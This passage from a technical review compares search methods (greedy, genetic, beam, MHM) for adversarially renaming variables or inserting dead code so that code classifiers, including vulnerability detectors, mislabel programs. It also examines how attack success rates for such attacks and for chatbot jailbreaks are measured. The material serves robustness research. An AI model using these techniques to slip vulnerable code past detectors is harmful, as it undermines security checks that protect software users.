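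Selection reduces variety further. ALERT always keeps the fittest chromosomes, even when they are nearly identical, and a program with few variables has a tiny population. In the two-variable example, both surviving chromosomes may contain `x` after one round. *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a particle-swarm attack, which also moves a group of candidates through the search space. It starts some candidates from the most similar names and others from random ones, so that the search doesn't settle in one region too early.

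A genetic search may also make more changes than it needs. ALERT's fitness function measures only the fall in the classifier's confidence, so a chromosome with eight new names beats one with two if it lowers confidence slightly more. The effect also appears in attacks on text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that its genetic attack changed just under twice as many words as two other methods.

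### Why results vary between runs

With the same victim model and candidate pools, ALERT's greedy stage makes the same choices every time. The genetic stage uses random numbers to decide whether to apply crossover or mutation, where to cut, and which names to try, so two runs on the same program can end differently. In the two-variable example, about 91% of runs would find the successful pair in the first round.

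Repeating the same attack can also raise the success rate. If one run has a 60% chance of succeeding on a program, three independent runs have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, but they use up to three times as many queries. A reported success rate is therefore easier to interpret if readers know the number of runs and whether the rate is an average across runs or counts a program as a success when any run succeeds.

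Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, accounted for this variation when they compared genetic with random search. They ran each search ten times on each of 350 Java methods, with different random seeds, and used statistical tests on the results. Because they also tried two measures of performance, this took 14,000 runs. They could have covered more Java methods with fewer repeats, but judged the repeats more important.

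Small differences between attacks can come from such variation. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, tested both the greedy stage and the full ALERT attack on a CodeT5 model that summarises Java code. The greedy stage succeeded in 82.59% of cases and full ALERT in 82.51%. These rates probably come from separate runs, because ALERT runs the greedy stage first and, within a single run, can only add to its successes. The paper also gives a number in brackets after each rate, 2.10 for greedy and 1.89 for ALERT. If these are standard deviations, the gap of 0.08 points is too small to show that either attack is better.

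### Evolving structural changes and dead code

Genes can encode more than variable names. In Applis and colleagues' attack, each gene pairs a place in the program's syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, with one of seven rewrites to apply there. These include renaming a variable, adding an unused one, and wrapping an expression in an `if(true)` statement. The search starts with ten copies of the program, each with one random rewrite. Chromosomes can grow to 20 rewrites, but mutation sometimes removes one, which helps remove changes that contribute nothing.

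Applis and colleagues attacked code2vec, which predicts a method's name from its body. Its F1 score, based here on how many words the predicted and real names share, started at 0.50. After 14 rounds, genetic search had lowered it to 0.40, and random search had lowered it to 0.47. The rewrites that survived selection were mostly `if(true)` statements and small wrapper functions, while renamed variables were the rarest. Applis and colleagues attribute this to the way code2vec samples paths through the syntax tree, since an added condition creates six new nodes and a renaming creates none. The result may not carry over to CodeBERT, which works on the text of the code.

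Other attacks evolve the code itself. *Deceiving neural source code classifiers* (Ferretti and Saletta, 2021) evolves harmless code and injects it into a program to change the label the classifier assigns. *Evolutionary Approaches for Adversarial Attacks on Neural Source Code Classifiers* (Mercuri, Saletta and Ferretti, 2023) applies behaviour-preserving rewrites to existing programs until a vulnerability detector's prediction flips, using the detector's output as the fitness.

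Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EaTVul*, use genetic search to choose which dead code to insert into a vulnerable function. They first train a detector of their own and identify the words that lead it to label functions as safe. ChatGPT writes short snippets using those words. A program-analysis tool removes the snippets that don't compile or that depend on the original program's data, and the rest are the candidates for the search.

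Where ALERT evolves names for one program at a time, EaTVul looks for snippets that work on a whole group of programs. The fitness of a snippet s is

score(s) = ASR(D with s inserted) − λ × length(s)

where D is the group of vulnerable programs and λ sets the penalty for each line of code. Scoring one snippet on a group of 100 programs therefore takes 100 queries, but the attacker can use a successful snippet again.

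EaTVul sorts the snippets into clusters by score and keeps the best two clusters. The clustering is fuzzy, so a snippet can belong partly to several clusters, which is meant to keep the search from narrowing too soon. Crossover joins two snippets end to end, and the search stops when one of the results fools the detector on every program in the group. EaTVul has no mutation step, so it can combine the snippets in its pool but can't alter them.

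Liu and colleagues compared genetic selection of snippets with random selection. On the five most vulnerable test cases, genetic selection succeeded 100% of the time and random selection 53.3%. On the top 20, the rates were 79.8% and 45.4%. This shows that the choice of snippet matters, but the comparison did not include greedy search, which might have found equally good snippets.

Some of EaTVul's successes may also not be adversarial examples, because the code it inserts, like added log statements, may change the program's output. One snippet that Liu and colleagues show contains a loop that prints ten lines of text, which would change the output if the attack inserted it where the program would run it.

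### Searching for several goals at once

An attacker may want to change the label with as few edits as possible. Applis and colleagues tried to build this goal into the fitness function by giving equal weight to the fall in F1 and a penalty for the number of rewrites. This failed because each additional rewrite lowered F1 by about as much as it raised the penalty. The fitness hardly changed, so the search became little better than random.

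Multi-objective search avoids this by keeping the goals separate. Zhou and colleagues' attack, MOAA, tries to fool the model, stay close to the original program's meaning, and change few tokens. It is based on NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that ranks versions by whether another version beats them. Suppose version A has a confidence of 0.40 after three renamings, B has 0.45 after one, and C has 0.47 after two. C ranks below B because B has both lower confidence and fewer renamings. A and B share the top rank because A has the lower confidence and B has fewer renamings. *Butterfly Effect Attack* (2022) explains that NSGA-II breaks ties in favour of versions that have few others near them, which keeps the population varied. MOAA therefore returns a set of different adversarial examples for a program, whereas ALERT returns one.

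MOAA also uses CodeT5 to suggest new names, and this may matter as much as the search. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is an FFmpeg function that adds an item to a queue. Greedy search renamed everything it could, including `queue` to `port`, but the prediction stayed the same, and full ALERT also failed. MOAA succeeded by renaming only `queue`, to `p_list`. If `p_list` had been in ALERT's pool and `queue` had been first in its variable ranking, the greedy stage would have tested exactly this program. The name was probably missing from the pool, in which case no number of genetic rounds would have found it.

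## What exactly does attack success rate measure?

Yang and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) formally as

ASR = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|

where M is the victim model, x′ is the rewritten program that the attack returns for x, and the bars count the members of a set. X is the set of eligible programs. To belong to X, a program must have at least one local variable, and the victim model must classify it correctly before the attack.

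Attack success rate counts programs rather than attempts. ALERT may submit two thousand rewrites of one program, and if a single rewrite gets a wrong label, the program counts as one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same point about red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a generative AI system. The rate there is the share of goals that the attacker reached, however many attempts each one took.

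### Which programs count

If the classifier already mislabels a program, no attack is needed to make it wrong. Counting such programs as successes would raise the rate for an inaccurate classifier even if the attack never worked. The table shows how much this matters for Yang and colleagues' two CodeBERT classifiers, which had accuracies of 63.76% in vulnerability detection and 96.97% in clone detection. The first row gives their published rates, and the other two are calculated from them.

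| Denominator | Successes | Vulnerability detection | Clone detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified programs | Labels the attack changed | 53.62% | 27.79% |
| All programs | Labels the attack changed | 34.2% | 26.9% |
| All programs | Labels the attack changed, plus initial errors | 70.4% | 30.0% |

The three rates are close in clone detection because the classifier makes few errors. In vulnerability detection, the highest rate is about twice the lowest for the same model and attack.

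A paper's definition of ASR doesn't always make clear whether the rate includes programs that the model misclassified before the attack. Du and colleagues define ASR as a percentage of the programs in "a given code dataset", but they say they skip misclassified programs in their experiment. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, give a formula that averages over the whole dataset and, read literally, counts these initial errors as successes. Their results are inconsistent with that reading. Their CodeBERT vulnerability classifier was 61.86% accurate, so initial errors alone would have produced a rate of 38.14%, but they report 36.12% for MHM. Duan and colleagues attack only correctly classified programs. For code summarisation, they similarly leave out programs whose summaries already score zero.

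Programs without a renameable variable raise a similar problem. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 programs correctly, 100 of them have no local variables, and a renaming attack succeeds on 450. The attack success rate is 50% if we exclude those 100 programs and 45% if we include them. Du and colleagues skip programs without identifiers only when they test renaming attacks. Their structural attack, which adds dead code and rewrites loops, may therefore have a larger denominator than the renaming attacks in the same table.

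The formula also counts any wrong label as a success. In authorship attribution, an attack succeeds if the classifier attributes the program to any other programmer. Framing one particular person is harder, and the published rate doesn't measure how often that would work. In vulnerability detection, each program has only one possible wrong label, but the rate combines vulnerable programs labeled safe with safe programs labeled vulnerable. If an attack flips 80 of 400 vulnerable programs and 420 of 600 safe ones, all correctly classified beforehand, its success rate is 50%, but someone trying to hide a vulnerability would succeed only 20% of the time.

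### From success rate to robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of all test programs that the model classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under attack. If a is the accuracy before the attack and s is the success rate, the attack takes away a share s of the correct answers, so

robust accuracy ≈ a × (1 − s).

The next table applies this to all six of Yang and colleagues' victim models.

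| Task | Model | Accuracy | ALERT's ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 63.76% | 53.62% | 29.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 76.95% | 14.7% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.97% | 27.79% | 70.0% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.36% | 7.96% | 89.6% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.35% | 35.78% | 58.0% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.48% | 61.47% | 34.5% |

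Both vulnerability detectors end up with accuracy well below the roughly 54% that a detector would get by always answering "safe". Such a detector would also have an attack success rate of zero, because no rewrite could change its answer. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported too.

The formula is exact if both figures come from the same test set and the success rate covers every correctly classified program. If the attack left out programs it couldn't rename, the formula gives too low a figure, because those programs keep their correct labels. The corrected formula is a × (1 − (1 − u) × s), where u is the share of correctly classified programs that the attack left out.

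The authorship results may show the size of this effect. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of eligible programs, but we can infer it from their percentages. The test set has 132 programs, and 109 is the only denominator up to that size that produces MHM's 19.27% success rate against CodeBERT (21 out of 109). The other five authorship rates, which complete the results for two models and three attacks, also fit 109. If the inference is right, ALERT's 35.78% is 39 programs. An accuracy of 90.35% on 132 programs means about 119 correct answers, so about ten correctly classified programs are missing from the denominator. If those ten had no variable to rename, the robust accuracy is (119 − 39) / 132, or 60.6%, instead of 58.0%.

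### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack succeeds only by finding an adversarial example, but it can fail even when one exists, because the search may miss it. The ASR is therefore a lower bound on the share of eligible programs that have an adversarial example in the search space, provided that the successful rewrites preserve behaviour. For the same reason, the robust accuracies in the table are upper bounds. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) labels its results for image classifiers in this way.

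A second attack can raise the lower bound. On the authorship task, MHM and ALERT drew names from the same candidate pools, and by the inferred counts, MHM succeeded on 21 of the 109 programs and ALERT on 39. If ALERT's 39 include all 21 that MHM succeeded on, the two attacks together found adversarial examples for 39 programs. If they had no program in common, the total is 60. The combined lower bound is therefore between 36% and 55%, and the two published rates aren't enough to narrow that range.

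Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a failed test should change one's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that the test succeeds if the weakness exists, and q₀ the chance if it doesn't. After n independent failures, the odds that the weakness exists are the earlier odds multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur applies this to whole AI systems, but it also works for a single program. In that case q₀ is zero, because no search can find an adversarial example that doesn't exist. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of having an adversarial example and, when one exists, the attack finds it 60% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the program has one is still 29%. After three independent failures, it is 6%. Repeating a greedy search that makes the same choices every time would leave it at 29%.

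In practice, we can know q₁ only by comparing the attack with an exhaustive search. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) makes this comparison for systems that infer a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, where the attacker corrupts the examples. In two groups of tasks, no single edit was enough. With two edits, exact search found attacks in both groups and greedy search found none in either, because the first edit could look harmless until the second was in place. Beam search with a width of 32 did as well as exact search. Even an exact search covers only the candidates it was given, so a name outside the pool might still work.

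Exhaustive search is practical only for small search spaces, such as those of programs with one or two variables. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) calls the accuracy that remains after testing every allowed change "oracle accuracy". One short English sentence with up to three typing errors, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, has 2,951 versions to test.

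For larger search spaces, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace the test. Han and colleagues obtain one by changing how the classifier answers. Their method makes 100 copies of a program, randomly alters characters in most of its identifiers, and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. If the attacker renames r of the program's h identifiers, and each copy keeps k identifiers intact, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's names is

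β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from h. With ten identifiers, one of them intact in each copy, and two renamed by the attacker, β is 0.2. If the correct label had 90% of the votes, the attack could remove at most a fifth of them, which leaves 72%. The label is safe as long as the remaining share is above half, which in this example holds for up to four renamed identifiers. (The actual calculation also allows for the uncertainty of estimating the vote from 100 copies.)

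Han and colleagues certified classifiers against changes to an average of 1.63 out of 6.55 identifiers per program for vulnerability detection, and 2.39 out of 8.20 for clone detection. Unlike an attack's failure, this result doesn't depend on a candidate pool. But it applies to the voting version of the classifier, not the ordinary one. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the proof treats the altered identifiers as blank, whereas some characters of the attacker's names may survive.

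### Sampling error

A different sample of test programs would give a different success rate. A confidence interval shows how large this variation is likely to be. For a success rate p on n programs, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ALERT's 39 successes on 109 authorship programs, it runs from 27.4% to 45.1%. The vulnerability test set is much larger. CodeBERT classified about 1,742 of its 2,732 functions correctly, and if nearly all of those were eligible, the interval around 53.62% runs from about 51% to 56%.

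The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same interval for the authorship data (26.8% to 44.8%), but it is unreliable when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. If an attack fails on 20 out of 20 programs, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both methods on simulated data. With 100 test items, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for success-or-failure results.

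Both formulas assume that the programs are independent, which is doubtful for these datasets. The authorship data has several files by each programmer, Devign's functions come from two projects, and the clone detection data covers only ten frequently used functions. If an attack works on one file by a programmer, it may be more likely to work on that programmer's other files. The test set then contains less information than the same number of independent programs would, and the correct interval is wider than the formulas give. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters also gives unreliable intervals when the dataset is small.

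Comparing two attacks needs a different calculation, because both usually run on the same programs. On the inferred authorship counts, ALERT succeeded on 18 more programs than MHM, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. If ALERT succeeded on all of MHM's 21 programs and 18 others, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is 10 to 23 points. If the two attacks had no successes in common, the interval is 3 to 30 points. ALERT is ahead in both cases, but a smaller gap could be convincing in the first and not in the second. Readers need the results for each program, not only the two rates, to work out the interval.

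None of these intervals covers the variation that comes from training the victim model again or from randomness in the attack.

### Repeated runs

Counting a program as a success if any of several runs succeeds can raise the rate of a random attack, but the average rate for one run isn't enough to predict by how much. In each of the table's three sets of programs, a single run succeeds 20% of the time on average. Only the first set reaches 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) after five independent runs.

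| Chance of success per run | Average for one run | Success in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every program | 20% | 67% |
| 40% for half the programs, 0% for the rest | 20% | 46% |
| 100% for a fifth of the programs, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in chatbots. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. At most settings, about 20% of individual responses succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, which controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

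They also criticise a published comparison between two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. One had a success rate of 89%, measured with 392 responses per request, and the other had a rate of 31%, measured with a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the gap could come largely from the number of attempts.

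A fine-tuned code classifier normally returns the same prediction for the same program, so resubmitting a program doesn't help. Repeating an attack can add successes only if the attack is random, like MHM or ALERT's genetic stage. Counting the programs on which any run succeeded can give a tighter lower bound on how many programs have adversarial examples, but comparing that count with the result of another attack's single run would repeat the mistake in the jailbreak study.

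### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. They distinguish the rate researchers observe from the quantity it is meant to estimate, such as the probability that an attack succeeds on a certain kind of program. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each observed rate accurately measures its underlying quantity.

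A definition of attack success rate specifies what counts as success, which population the test inputs represent, and what resources the attacker has. For a code classifier, success means a wrong label on a program whose behaviour is unchanged. The population might be C functions from large open-source projects, or solutions to contest problems. The resources include access to confidence scores, the query budget, the permitted rewrites and the candidate pool. Kaur similarly points out that changing the attack, the scoring rule or the sample changes the measured rate even when the model stays the same.

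A comparison of attacks is coherent if these things are the same for both, except for whatever is under study. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compares search algorithms for attacking text classifiers under the same search space or query budget, to isolate the effect of the search method. Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same candidate names as ALERT, but the two attacks still used different numbers of queries.

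Comparing two victim models is harder, because each has its own set of correctly classified programs. Suppose model A classifies 60 of 100 programs correctly, and model B classifies the same 60 and 30 harder ones correctly. An attack flips the same 12 of the shared 60 for both models, and 24 of B's additional 30. Its success rate is 12/60, or 20%, against A and 36/90, or 40%, against B. But B is at least as good as A on every program, and its robust accuracy is higher (54% against 48%). The attack's success rate is higher against B only because B classified the harder programs correctly. Computing the rate on the 60 shared programs would give 20% for both models.

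This problem is worse in comparisons between tasks. The attack success rates against CodeBERT of 53.62% in vulnerability detection and 27.79% in clone detection come from different languages, kinds of input and fine-tuned models. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons between categories of harmful requests on similar grounds, since one category may contain easier requests than another.

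Measurement validity can fail even when everything else matches. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of the programs, and the test recognises a share t of the real successes but also accepts a share f of the failures, the expected rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α).

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two chatbots have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the system that judges the responses is right 80% of the time for both. Because it makes different kinds of error on each, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. With code classifiers, anyone can check whether the predicted label changed, so the errors come mainly from rewrites that alter the program's behaviour and from wrong labels in the dataset. If an attack really succeeds on 30% of programs and the test wrongly counts 10% of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 37%. An equally good attack measured without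 such errors would score 30% and look worse.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They add that these problems often can't be corrected later unless the researchers kept detailed logs. For a code classifier, a log would need to record the original prediction for each test program, whether the attack could rename anything in it, and the result of every run.

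## Does genetic search succeed more often than greedy search?

Genetic search succeeds more often than greedy search on average, but its advantage varies a lot between victim models, and it needs many more queries. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments. Yang and colleagues measured how much ALERT's genetic stage adds after greedy search has failed. Wen and colleagues ran greedy and genetic search separately on the same programs with the same candidate names, so either could succeed more often.

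### Adding a genetic stage after greedy search

Yang and colleagues attacked six victim models with ALERT's greedy stage alone and with the full attack. The last column of the table, calculated from their published rates, gives the share of greedy search's failures that the genetic stage turned into successes.

| Victim model | Task | Greedy stage alone | Full ALERT | Genetic stage, on greedy's failures |
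|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 49.42% | 53.62% | 8.3% |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 23.20% | 27.79% | 6.0% |
| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 30.28% | 35.78% | 7.9% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 71.98% | 76.95% | 17.7% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 6.75% | 7.96% | 1.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 46.79% | 61.47% | 27.6% |

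If greedy search succeeds on a share g of the eligible programs and the full attack on a share f, the genetic stage had a share 1 − g left to work on and succeeded on f − g. Its own success rate is therefore

(f − g) / (1 − g).

For CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, this is (0.5362 − 0.4942) / (1 − 0.4942), or about 8%.

Averaged over the three tasks, the genetic stage raised the attack success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT. (The three greedy rates for GraphCodeBERT actually average 41.84%, so the published 42.17% is probably a slip.)

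ALERT's genetic stage can only add to greedy search's successes, so this experiment could not have shown that genetic search is worse. It does show that greedy search sometimes failed even when the search space contained adversarial examples.

The genetic stage succeeded on a much larger share of greedy search's failures against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT. If the inferred count of 109 eligible authorship programs is right, greedy search failed on 76 of them against CodeBERT, and the genetic stage succeeded on 6 of those 76. Against GraphCodeBERT, greedy search failed on 58, and the genetic stage succeeded on 16 of them. The 95% Wilson intervals for these shares are 4% to 16% for CodeBERT and 18% to 40% for GraphCodeBERT, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

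The figure in the last column can be low even if the genetic stage searched well. Some of the remaining programs may have no adversarial example among the allowed renamings, and the genetic stage can't help with a program that has only one variable. In clone detection, GraphCodeBERT still answered correctly on 92% of the eligible programs after both stages, but the success rate doesn't show how many of those were impossible to attack with the allowed renamings.

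The genetic stage made about two thirds of ALERT's queries but contributed only about 12% of its successes on CodeBERT and 14% on GraphCodeBERT. This is partly because it ran on the harder programs.

Extra queries alone do not guarantee a higher success rate. MHM, the random method, drew from the same candidate names and used about twice as many queries as full ALERT, yet it averaged only 24.99% on CodeBERT and 30.23% on GraphCodeBERT, below the greedy stage alone. But MHM started each program from scratch. A closer test would take the programs on which greedy search failed and use the genetic stage's queries for something simpler, such as renaming each variable a second time, as BeamAttack does. Without that test, the gain shows that it helps to search further after greedy search fails, but crossover and mutation may account for only part of it.

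### Running the two searches separately

Wen and colleagues tested each search method on the same twelve victim models, one for each combination of three models and four tasks. The candidate names came from the token-based pool, and genetic search had the same settings as in ALERT. Unlike in ALERT, it ran on every program, including those that greedy search could have handled, and it did not start from greedy search's results.

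The last column of the table divides the average number of queries for genetic search by the average for greedy search.

| Victim model | Task | Greedy | Genetic | Gap in points | Query ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 33.94% | 38.53% | +4.59 | 13.4 |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 23.67% | 25.43% | +1.76 | 4.1 |
| CodeBERT | Code classification | 49.50% | 56.27% | +6.77 | 5.8 |
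| CodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 54.58% | 41.08% | −13.50 | 1.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 48.48% | 65.66% | +17.18 | 9.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 17.50% | 21.24% | +3.74 | 5.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Code classification | 37.76% | 48.72% | +10.96 | 4.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability detection | 58.02% | 75.90% | +17.88 | 4.2 |
| CodeT5 | Authorship attribution | 73.79% | 74.76% | +0.97 | 6.0 |
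| CodeT5 | Clone detection | 4.29% | 3.79% | −0.50 | 1.5 |
| CodeT5 | Code classification | 69.19% | 62.97% | −6.22 | 2.7 |
| CodeT5 | Vulnerability detection | 70.97% | 77.01% | +6.04 | 1.9 |

Genetic search had the higher success rate in nine of the twelve cases. It averaged 49.28% against 45.14% for greedy search, and used about 6.2 times as many queries.

Genetic search's average lead of about four points comes entirely from GraphCodeBERT, where genetic search averaged 52.88% and greedy search 40.44%. On the other two models, the methods were practically level on average, at 40.33% and 40.42% on CodeBERT and 54.63% and 54.56% on CodeT5, although they differed on individual tasks.

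Some of genetic search's nine wins are also very small. In authorship attribution, the three victim models classified only 109, 99 and 103 programs correctly before the attack, so its leads amount to 5 programs for CodeBERT, 17 for GraphCodeBERT and one for CodeT5. Since genetic search is random, another run could easily reverse a lead of one program. Genetic search lost to greedy search on CodeT5 in clone detection by a similarly small margin, about 19 programs out of more than 3,800.

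Genetic search's advantage doesn't depend on a particular set of names. It also had the higher average success rate with the code-based candidate pool (by 2.5 points) and with random strings as names (by 7.5 points).

### Why genetic search sometimes loses

The largest gap in favor of greedy search is too large to be due to sampling. In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT classified about 1,750 functions correctly, and greedy search succeeded on roughly 235 more of them than genetic search did. But on GraphCodeBERT, with the same task and test set, genetic search's success rate was almost 18 percentage points higher than greedy search's.

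Genetic search can in principle reach every program that greedy search can, because both choose from the same names. But it may never try a useful name that greedy search would have tested, or may discard it during selection. Genetic search is potentially more useful when the effect of one name depends on the others, as in the earlier example with `a` and `b`. The victim models may differ in how often this happens, but success rates alone don't show how often it does.

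MHM offers a clue about what went wrong on CodeBERT, because its rates in vulnerability detection rise and fall with those of genetic search:

| Victim model | Greedy | Beam, width 2 | Genetic | MHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 54.58% | 54.92% | 41.08% | 38.84% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 58.02% | 59.35% | 75.90% | 70.57% |
| CodeT5 | 70.97% | 72.35% | 77.01% | 76.55% |

MHM and genetic search both rely on random changes, unlike greedy and beam search. CodeBERT's vulnerability detector was harder to attack with random changes, and the other two were easier. The cause could be a property of the models or a detail of the code that the two random methods share.

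Genetic search's three losses may also be partly due to searching less in those cases. It used only 1.5 to 2.7 times as many queries as greedy search in them, while in eight of its nine wins it used at least four times as many. But in the ninth win, on CodeT5 in vulnerability detection, it used only 1.9 times as many, and the benchmark's unusually high query counts are doubtful.

### Other ways to improve on greedy search

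Genetic search's advantage might come partly from keeping several versions of the program instead of one. Beam search does this too, so its results help separate that effect from the rest of the genetic method. The table shows averages over all twelve victim models, with query counts given relative to greedy search. PWVS is a variant of greedy search that recalculates the effect of each variable after every renaming.

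| Search method | Average ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| MHM | 38.00% | 7.1 |
| Greedy | 45.14% | 1.0 |
| RNNS | 45.76% | 1.1 |
| CodeAttack, renaming only | 46.03% | 5.4 |
| Beam, width 2 | 46.10% | 1.8 |
| PWVS | 46.13% | 1.3 |
| Genetic | 49.28% | 6.2 |

The five methods that build on greedy choices, including greedy search itself, have success rates within one percentage point of each other. Keeping a second version of the program in the beam raised greedy search's success rate by only 0.96 points. A wider beam might have done better. For text classifiers, *Searching for a Search Method* found that a beam of eight came within about 1.2% of particle-swarm search, the other top performer, with fewer queries.

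Wen and colleagues call genetic search the most effective method but still recommend greedy search when the number of queries matters, since it achieves most of the successes with about a sixth of the queries.

A genetic stage doesn't guarantee a higher success rate than a greedy attack that uses different candidate names. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random against CodeT5 on four tasks. They added a filter that discards unpromising rewrites before the full model evaluates them and lowers the success rate by less than 1% on average. Only ALERT has a genetic stage. RNNS had a higher success rate than ALERT on all four tasks, including 38.10% to 16.60% in clone detection and 85.88% to 85.14% in vulnerability detection, and WIR-Random had a higher rate than ALERT on three. The attacks also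 differ in their candidate names, so these results don't show that greedy search is the better method.

### Which programs each method breaks

Two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different programs. To measure this, Wen and colleagues ran pairs of methods independently and counted a program as a success if either method succeeded on it. They did not pair plain greedy search with genetic search in this way, but beam search is a good substitute for greedy search because it succeeded on nearly all the same programs, plus a few more.

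If B is the success rate of beam search, G that of genetic search and U their combined rate, the share of programs that both methods broke is

B + G − U.

Only beam search succeeded on a share U − G of the programs, and only genetic search succeeded on a share U − B. In vulnerability detection, the average rates are 62.21% for beam search, 64.66% for genetic search and 82.29% for the two combined, so both methods succeeded on the same 44.58% of the programs. The next table gives this calculation for all four tasks, assuming that the combined rates come from the same runs as the separate ones.

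| Task | Both | Beam only | Genetic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 38.4% |
| Clone detection | 13.9% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 80.7% |
| Code classification | 48.6% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 38.8% |
| Vulnerability detection | 44.6% | 17.6% | 20.1% | 17.7% |

In authorship attribution, genetic search succeeded on nearly every program that beam search did, and on some others. In vulnerability detection, the two methods' success rates differ by only 2.45 points, but each succeeded on many functions where the other failed, and together these make up more than a third of the functions.

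One way to gauge that disagreement is to compare the actual combined rate with the rate expected if the two methods succeeded independently, which is 1 − (1 − B)(1 − G) for each victim model. In vulnerability detection, the expected rate averages 85.8%, close to the actual 82.29%. In authorship attribution, it averages 78.4%, far above the actual 61.6%, because the two methods tend to succeed on the same programs.

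Other pairings support the division between methods that choose the best name for each variable and methods that rely on random changes:

| Pair | First method alone | Second method alone | Combined | Combined, vulnerability detection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic and CodeAttack | 49.28% | 46.03% | 56.70% | 81.65% |
| Genetic and RNNS | 49.28% | 45.76% | 56.17% | 80.77% |
| Genetic and beam | 49.28% | 46.10% | 56.10% | 82.29% |
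| MHM and beam | 38.00% | 46.10% | 52.02% | 81.63% |
| MHM and genetic | 38.00% | 49.28% | 51.44% | 68.26% |
| CodeAttack and beam | 46.03% | 46.10% | 48.74% | 63.71% |

MHM is much weaker than CodeAttack on its own, by 38.00% to 46.03%, but it adds more successful attacks when combined with beam search, because CodeAttack mostly breaks programs that beam search would break anyway. The value of a second attack therefore depends on which programs it breaks as well as how many.

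MHM adds 19.4 points to beam search in vulnerability detection, but only 1.0 in authorship attribution, 2.2 in clone detection and 1.0 in code classification. Wen and colleagues conclude from their overlap figures that MHM finds more unique adversarial examples than the other methods. Their combined rates don't support this, since genetic search adds more to beam search than MHM does in all four tasks.

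### Seeded and independent combinations

ALERT also combines two searches, but its genetic stage starts from the names that greedy search chose. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, this combination averaged 47.78%, compared with 49.28% for genetic search alone and 56.10% for independent genetic and beam searches. They attribute the shortfall to ALERT's reuse of the greedy results, which lets it improve on greedy search but not always on genetic search. This fits with the lack of variety in ALERT's starting population. If greedy search chose poor names, the genetic stage starts from them, whereas an independent search may never choose them.

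Some of the figures behind that average look odd. ALERT's rates in authorship attribution and code classification, 52.07% and 52.15%, are exactly the same as those of greedy search alone. Since ALERT keeps all of greedy search's successes, its genetic stage would have added no successes on any of the three models in either task. Yang and colleagues had found gains of 5.50 and 14.68 points in authorship attribution, using the same dataset and nearly the same settings.

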